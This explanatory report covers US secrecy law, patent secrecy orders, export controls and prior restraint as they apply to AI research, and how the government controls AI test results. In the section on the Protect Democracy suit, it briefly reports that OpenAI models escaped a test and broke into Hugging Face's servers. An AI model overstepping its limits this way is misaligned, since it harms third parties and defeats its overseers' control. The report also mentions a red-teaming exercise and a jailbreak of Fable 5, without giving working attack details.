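The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that conflicts of this kind, in cryptography and other fields, led to a National Academy of Sciences study. The panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, reported in 1982. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying work that clearly needed secrecy. For a narrow grey area, it suggested that contracts could give the funding agency sixty days to ask for changes, but no power to order them.

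President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) dropped the grey area in September 1985. It covered federally funded fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. An agency that wanted to keep such work secret had to classify it, unless another statute, such as an export law, already restricted it. The directive does not cover research that a company pays for itself, so an AI developer cannot rely on it when officials ask it not to disclose a privately funded finding.

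### The 1987 order on Shamir's identification scheme

The voluntary review did not prevent another mistaken secrecy order. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way to prove your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Their method was an early practical use of zero-knowledge proofs, which Google later used to withhold its quantum circuits.

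In a simplified version, an identity card holds a secret number s, and a public register lists v, which is 1/s². All the arithmetic is done modulo n, a large number whose factors nobody knows. The card picks a random number r and sends its square to the card reader, which then requests either r or r × s. The reader can check the first answer by squaring it, and the second by squaring it and multiplying by v. An impostor can prepare for one request but not both, and so has a one-in-two chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty. The answers do not reveal s, because the card sends it only when multiplied by the random number r.

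The patent application mentioned "potential military applications," so the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline for doing so. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the work that disclosing it carried penalties, and to list every foreigner who had seen it. The inventors had already presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at an international congress of mathematicians.

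Shamir told the organisers of an upcoming conference that they might have to destroy their copies of his paper. Word spread, and several computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA. Within two days the Patent Office rescinded the order. The official reason was that the inventors were not Americans. Defence spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known this, or if it had known that the work was already public. Shamir believed the NSA had intervened on his behalf and thanked it when he gave his talk in May. The agency declined to comment. Landau suggests it had a practical reason to help, since researchers who trusted the NSA would keep sending it their papers.

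### Why the arrangement faded

Researchers tolerated the review because it rarely interfered with their work and they could ignore its advice. Inman later said it "fell apart" after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency turned to research funding and technical standards, where it had more control. Inman also said that foreign governments and others had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had feared. He said that, with hindsight, he would have taken more interest in how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect private and government information.

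Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the arrangement suited unusual conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. OpenAI alone released more than 300 results in October 2026, though these were from across mathematics, not just cryptography. The NSA can still easily contact a few leading developers, but it cannot contact everyone who uses their models to look for weaknesses.

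The agency also knew enough about cryptography to judge the papers it received. It would still be a natural reviewer for an attack on a cipher, but a developer's next finding might concern a pathogen or a flaw in hospital software, and no single agency has the same expertise in all three areas.

Journals took long enough to assess a paper that the NSA could read it without delaying publication. A developer can now post a paper on its own website as soon as it is ready, so waiting for officials adds a delay. Anthropic still gave the government drafts of its lattice papers before publishing them, much as MIT had done with its cryptography results.

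A professor who disagreed with the NSA in 1981 could publish anyway. At an AI company, management usually decides what gets published, so an agency can silence many researchers by persuading a few executives. The reported request of 2026 also applied to the research itself, before there was a manuscript for an appeal committee to read.

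## How governments control their own AI test results

An official who wants a company's finding withheld has to persuade the company, but can tell a government agency not to publish its own test results. Developers now give government evaluators access to unreleased models, so this power covers some of the earliest information that anyone outside a developer has about what a new model can do.

### From access to publication

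The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

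An evaluation begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how well a model could answer dangerous questions if it refuses them. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. CAISI shares its findings with the rest of the government and with the developer, which may then change the model. Any public report comes after these steps, and there may not be one.

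The process can stop at any of these points. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to lend its model, and officials can ask it to decline. Results from a classified test stay secret unless somebody declassifies them, and a finished report can wait indefinitely for approval. Officials can also withdraw published material. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports, citing anonymous sources, that White House officials had CAISI take down its May announcement. A press-release service had already copied the text.

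### The red-teaming report of 2024

An earlier NIST report got as far as a finished draft. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Several dozen researchers worked in teams for two days, attacking Meta's Llama language model, Anote's platform for building and adapting models, a Robust Intelligence product meant to block attacks on AI systems, and Synthesia's video avatar generator. The teams guided their attacks with a list of generative AI risks from a framework NIST had recently published.

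They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found some of the framework's risk categories too loosely defined to be useful. Wired revealed in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term and never released it. Unnamed sources told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

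Nobody in that account gave an order or claimed the report was dangerous. Staff apparently expected a political objection and acted before anyone made it. A list of working attacks could have helped attackers, so NIST had a reason to cut the details or give the four companies time to respond. The criticism of the framework carried no such risk, and the organisations using the framework most needed to read it.

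### The halt to CAISI's assessments

CAISI published assessments of models until June 2026. That month, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI security. The instruction applied only to publication, and CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said the same thing.

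The Journal's sources gave work on the order as the only reason for the halt, and did not mention a dangerous passage in any earlier assessment. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, however, connects the halt with growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended the unit in talks with the administration, and had publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her published statement did not address the halt.

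In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then the order's 60-day deadline had passed and officials had declared their new testing framework complete, so the original reason for stopping was weaker. CAISI still did not resume publishing. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and gave no date for a restart.

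By November the unit also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. The White House had asked one director to resign in April, days after he started, and his successor left after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, as its budget is only $10 million a year.

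The news agency did not report that anyone had changed a finding. But an informal arrangement would make such interference hard to detect, because an official could discourage a report in conversation before anyone drafted it.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets them. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

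The order classifies the test for AI models but not the procedure for submitting them, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explains. Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a particular model has crossed it, according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework for how developers submit models and how "trusted partners," meaning selected outside organisations, get early access. Many people expected to read this unclassified framework.

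On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia went to the White House to go through the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), those present agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered.

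Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework reportedly covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run themselves, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

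Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive," but his statement did not include the result.

Like the June request to stagger GPT-5.6, the review can delay a product. Its effect on a developer's own findings is less clear. The order told officials to include nondisclosure rules that apply while the government has access to a model. Outsiders would need the text of these rules to tell whether they protect only the developer's secrets or also prevent the developer from describing what the government's testers found.

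They also cannot tell how voluntary the arrangement is. Developers gave officials feedback on the draft framework the same summer that export restrictions on Anthropic led the company to suspend two models worldwide within ninety minutes.

### The suit for the framework's records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests for the framework with four federal offices. The law gives anyone a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Ten days later, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September.

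Protect Democracy's complaint asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving or refusing early access. It says the group is not seeking the classified benchmarks. Protect Democracy argued that the case was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and officials apply the unpublished rules to each one. It contrasted this secrecy with the disclosures after OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks.

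The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

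| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute. The government invoked Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, because it had drawn up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 protects the president's communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

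The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the August remark, in which a White House official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the remark may have been careless. The framework may contain a few classified details about the threshold. In that case, the government would normally have to release whatever it could separate from them, but it says there is nothing to release. A judge can read the records in private to check such claims. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

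The group had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on. The only relevant record the government identified was the draft order, which it said included discussion with Justice Department lawyers. So the public has neither the rules nor the government's explanation of its legal authority to apply them.

### British testers and what their institute publishes

Officials can also prevent a foreign government's evaluator from making a finding. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until after a US review. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes this to a Politico report, which relied on a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with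 partners. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, and it is not publicly known whether the companies complied.

The stated reason makes some sense. If a model can find ways into American networks, each additional place that holds it is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But any weakness the British would have found during the delay stays in the model, and there is no report to leak or request under a records law. If the developer keeps to its release date, the delay also leaves testers less time before the public gets the model.

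The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a record of finding such weaknesses. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as evidence that AISI is better at the work. AISI has six to eight times CAISI's budget, depending on the account, and more than three times its staff. But the documents don't show that CAISI found nothing, because its findings may have stayed inside the government.

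AISI does not publish everything either. In its first set of results, in May 2024, it reported how five language models performed on tests of chemistry and biology, hacking, and resistance to misuse, but identified them only by colours. Readers could learn how severe the risks were, but not which products they affected. When AISI's findings appear in a developer's document, readers do learn which model had the weakness, but the developer writes that document and has an interest in how the weakness looks. AISI has no regulatory power and depends on the same companies for access to their next models, so it has a reason to avoid surprising them in public.

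### How much secrecy testing needs

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. Adversaries who saw it could work out which kinds of attack the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok acknowledges in an article otherwise critical of the order. Developers who saw the questions in advance could also train their models to do well on them. A columnist at Semafor adds that early access gives the United States a head start in offensive and defensive hacking, an advantage it would want to keep private anyway. He doubts that the framework conceals much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

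Commercial secrecy is another reason to withhold results. Companies lend CAISI models without their usual safeguards, and they would be less willing if they expected the details to appear in a public report. The partner lists could reveal the companies' customers.

Critics accept much of this but want the government to disclose the parts that would not help an attacker. On 3 August five Democratic senators requested an unclassified account of how the administration restricts access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that an unpredictable, secret process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Protect Democracy objects more generally that Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, that a company left out of the framework cannot find out why, and that outsiders cannot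 check whether officials favour particular firms or countries. Independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they may repeat its work or wrongly assume that it has covered the problem.

The reasons for hiding the benchmark don't justify also hiding the procedure for submitting a model. They are also weaker for CAISI's assessments, since the centre had been reporting models' capabilities and relative performance without disclosing a classified test. The government could have kept releasing those results while withholding particular methods.

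The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison works for a rating or a general conclusion, but less well for the full record of an AI test. A transcript of a successful attack on a model can show a reader how to repeat it, while crash data does not help anyone cause a crash.

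## Secrecy laws and export controls that reach private research

Officials can withhold CAISI's test results because the government owns them. To stop a developer from disclosing a finding it made with its own staff and money, they need a law that covers information the government does not own. The United States has no general law of this kind, only several narrow ones that Congress wrote for atomic weapons, patents and exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law against two of Anthropic's models.

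### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only officials authorized by the president, directly or by delegation, can classify something for the first time. The information must concern a listed subject, such as cryptology or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or paid someone else to.

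That last condition excludes most private findings from classification. Suppose a model running on its developer's own computers finds a flaw in a cipher. The government can't classify the result, however dangerous it is, unless the developer did the work under a government contract. Briefing the government can still complicate publication. If the developer sends its draft to the NSA and an analyst replies that the same attack would work on a military radio, that reply is classified. The draft remains unclassified, but the developer now has to publish it without revealing the reply.

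The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security." This gives cryptographers little protection, since an attack on a cipher that banks and armies use is clearly related to national security. Cryptographers depend much more on the ownership condition.

Officials and contractors who break secrecy rules can lose their clearances and their jobs, but prison sentences come from separate statutes. Section 798 of the federal criminal code makes publishing classified information about codes and ciphers a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, even for people who never held a clearance. It covers only information that an agency has already restricted for national security reasons, so an agency would first have to find some authority to restrict a private result before the law could apply to it.

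### Nuclear information from a model

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies even to information the government does not own. Its Restricted Data category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. Information that fits this definition is secret from the moment someone works it out, without anyone having to classify it, so lawyers describe it as "born secret." The Department of Energy, which administers the category, claims authority over Restricted Data that private people produce without government help.

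Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended that result. The government can also ask a court to forbid disclosure in advance, as it did against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

A language model could produce Restricted Data without anyone leaking it. Suppose a model trained on published physics combines several papers and correctly works out a design detail that the government still keeps secret. Under the Department of Energy's interpretation, the detail is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. A user who came across it by accident would probably not be committing a crime, because the law punishes disclosure made with a harmful aim or a reason to expect harm. An evaluator who included the transcript in a public report would be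 at greater risk and might not know it. The guides to which facts remain secret are themselves partly classified, and the department tells people with clearances not to confirm or deny what others have guessed.

A developer can't fully check its model's nuclear knowledge without the government. Since February 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal. The NNSA has tested Claude models in a classified setting. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024 using only unclassified information, and acknowledged that this limited what it could conclude about particular steps in building a weapon.

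In its reports, Anthropic discloses that the tests took place, but not how much nuclear help a model gave, on which questions, or whether a newer model gave more. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that flags worrying nuclear conversations, and that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. That figure doesn't measure what the model knows. The NNSA has good reason to withhold its questions, because they could reveal which facts the government considers secret, but a general comparison of successive models would reveal much less.

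No court has issued a final ruling on whether Congress can make information secret when a private person derives it from public sources, so it is unclear whether courts would uphold the born-secret rule if a developer challenged it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work on any subject, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks publication would be "detrimental to the national security," in the words of the U.S. Code, the office must issue a secrecy order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, this applies even when a private person or company fully owns the application. Davida, Nicolai and Shamir received their orders under this law.

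USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest prevents disclosures that would amount to an illegal export and otherwise leaves the inventor free to use the data. A stricter one requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified document. A general order covers the remaining cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor can petition to disclose the invention or to end the order, but the Patent Office passes the petition to a defence agency to decide. Each year the office expects only about five petitions to lift an order.

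At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In the previous twelve months, agencies had imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the NSA sponsored two. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unofficial web page, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 removals. These numbers are consistent with the official figures, but the page is a weak source.

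The government issued 25 new secrecy orders on private inventors in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists considers these "John Doe" orders constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints on private citizens, but as of 2013 it knew of no First Amendment challenge to one in court. Inventors have instead sued for compensation, which the Invention Secrecy Act allows. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic filed a claim against the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the next year.

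An inventor who defies a secrecy order can lose the patent and face the two-year prison sentence that threatened Davida. A developer can avoid the system by publishing without applying for a patent, as Inman said Davida could have. A purely mathematical attack on a cipher is probably too abstract to patent anyway.

### Exports that stay in the country

Export rules apply to far more researchers, because the law counts some conversations inside the United States as exports. The State Department controls military equipment and the "technical data" needed to design, build, operate or repair it. The Commerce Department controls civilian items with military uses, and the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them. Neither set of rules covers information unrelated to a controlled item, even if that information is dangerous.

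If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the rules treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents. Someone who deliberately exports without a required licence can get up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Two exemptions in Commerce's export rules protect most science. The first covers published information, meaning anything that anyone can get without restriction, for example from a journal or a public website. The second covers fundamental research before publication, if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Unlike NSDD-189, which protects only federally funded work, this second exemption applies regardless of who funds the research, so a company's scientists can qualify if the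 company leaves them free to publish.

A request like the NSA's has no legal force, but agreeing to it could bring a finding under export controls that had not covered it before. If a developer agrees to confine its cryptography research to a small group for national security reasons, then under the condition about restrictions that work may no longer count as fundamental research. The developer might then need a licence to show unpublished results to a foreign employee.

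### Code and files as speech

Courts have had the most trouble with information that is also a tool, such as source code. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department replied that he needed an arms-export licence. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that he could publish the paper but still required a licence for the code.

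A federal judge held in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on it, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

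Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary writing, since code also controls what a computer does. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the new export rules.

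In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files that let people make a gun with a 3-D printer. The State Department told the group to take the files down until officials decided whether it needed a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. When the group sued, a federal appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. The judges gave priority to national security and left open whether the files were protected speech. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over responsibility for such files and kept a licence requirement for those that a printer can use directly. The State Department then argued that the lawsuit was moot because it no longer regulated the files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department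 of State et al* (2023).

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) also avoided the constitutional question in a challenge to the arms-export rules. It decided that the rules did not cover what the plaintiff, Stagg, planned to say, so Stagg had no basis for suing.

None of these appeals produced a lasting ruling on whether the government can require a licence to publish technical information. Bernstein's experience suggests that a developer's explanation of a method is fairly safe, since the State Department stopped claiming control over his paper early on. Working attack code is closer to the gun files, because someone can use it without understanding it.

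### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received an export order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before the company could export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, without publishing a general rule.

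The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no evidence for that risk. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Someone had apparently asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models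 could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government published no account to compare with this one.

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out that the regulation names particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

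A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export at all. The customer gets answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce told companies in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which implies that the rules did not already cover it.

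Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. Foreign laboratories can train their own models on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a process called distillation, so access arguably gives away some of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

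On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask how he had reached his decision. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

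The government never had to defend the order in court. As with Bernstein, it changed its position before a court could give a final answer. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Legion then dropped its suit. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

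### Why the order did not reach papers about the models

The June order took two products off the market, but Anthropic was still free to describe them. That evening it published its statement explaining roughly how the jailbreak worked and what the model had done.

The law treats a model and a paper about it differently. A paper reporting that a model can find software flaws doesn't let a reader run or rebuild the model. Even if Commerce can treat a model as controlled technology, it would have to show that the paper itself contains such technology. It would then have to show that its own exemption for published information doesn't cover the paper, though it could try to narrow that exemption. A court would also review any resulting restriction under the First Amendment.

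The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that comes closer to controlling findings. As Harvard Law Review describes it, each answer from a model might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. If a model privately gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled missile part, the developer might have exported that technology. The June letter did not use this theory, and the theory would still not obviously apply to a published answer.

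Control of a model can still prevent research. Until 26 June, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use either model without a licence, and outsiders could not check the company's claims about the jailbreak until Fable 5 returned. The order also gave other developers a reason to cooperate with the government. In late June OpenAI agreed to the staggered release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access "customer by customer," according to an internal memo that Gold cites in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A company in that position might hesitate to refuse if the same officials asked it to leave something out of a paper. None of the accounts of June reports such a request.

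### An AI-found weakness in a cipher

Suppose a developer uses its own model, at its own expense, to find a practical attack on a cipher that websites use worldwide. It has no government contract covering the work and has received no classified information about it. It wants to publish a paper and the working code.

| Legal tool | Does it stop publication? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
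| Executive Order 13526 | No, because the government neither owns nor controls the result | Doing the work under a government contract |
| Atomic Energy Act | No, because the attack is not nuclear data | Nothing likely |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No, because there is no patent application | Applying for a patent |
| Export rules | Probably not for the paper, less certainly for the code | A new rule that narrows the exemption for published information |
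| An export order on the model | No, but it could stop further experiments | An order that also covered the model's answers |

The export rules would matter most before publication. Commerce's control list includes systems for defeating cryptographic protection, so an unpublished method for building one could be controlled technology. If the developer planned to publish and had accepted no restrictions, its foreign employees could probably work on the paper under the exemption for fundamental research. If the developer also published the code, Commerce's rules on encryption software might require it to tell the government where the code was posted.

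Suppose the NSA asks the developer to hold the paper for six months, and the developer agrees. Nothing in the table forbids the developer to change its mind and publish. But it may lose the exemption while it waits, and it could then need licences to discuss the attack with foreign employees or with foreign programmers repairing the affected software. Under the export rules, a developer that cooperates with the agency may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes immediately.

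## When a court can stop publication

Even if no secrecy law or export rule covers a finding, officials can sue and ask a judge to forbid its publication. In the United States they rarely win. But a judge can issue a temporary order within a day, which may stop a conference talk before any court has considered whether the order is lawful.

### The American test

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers as public nuisances. The Court said that in wartime a government might still stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of soldiers. Such facts are useful to an enemy for a short time and for an obvious purpose, such as sending a submarine to sink a ship.

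The government tried to use that exception forty years later in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). It wanted to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court repeated that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and held that the government had not overcome it.

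Each of the nine justices also wrote an opinion, and no single test had a majority. Lawyers most often cite Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which one other justice joined. Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret. He still voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

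Read literally, this test is very hard to meet. "Surely" rules out harm that is merely possible. "Direct" and "immediate" seem to exclude harm that depends on years of work by other people, and "irreparable" excludes harm the government could repair afterwards.

Temporary orders had already stopped the newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks when the Supreme Court decided *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In his concurrence, Justice Brennan warned against treating the case as approval for such orders in future.

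### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later a judge decided that a magazine article met Stewart's test for blocking publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. He wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin whose editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was futile.

On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. The department's lawyer telephoned two days later to ask the magazine not to publish, and another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

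The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a court forbid the disclosure of Restricted Data. The magazine replied that anyone diligent could find the same information in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the main concepts were not in the public literature. According to an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript.

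Warren (1979) sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 26 March. He accepted that some of the information was public, but it was scattered, and he found no correct description of the American design anywhere. It had taken skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together. He didn't think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry, but it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an omission nobody noticed for about a year.

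Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

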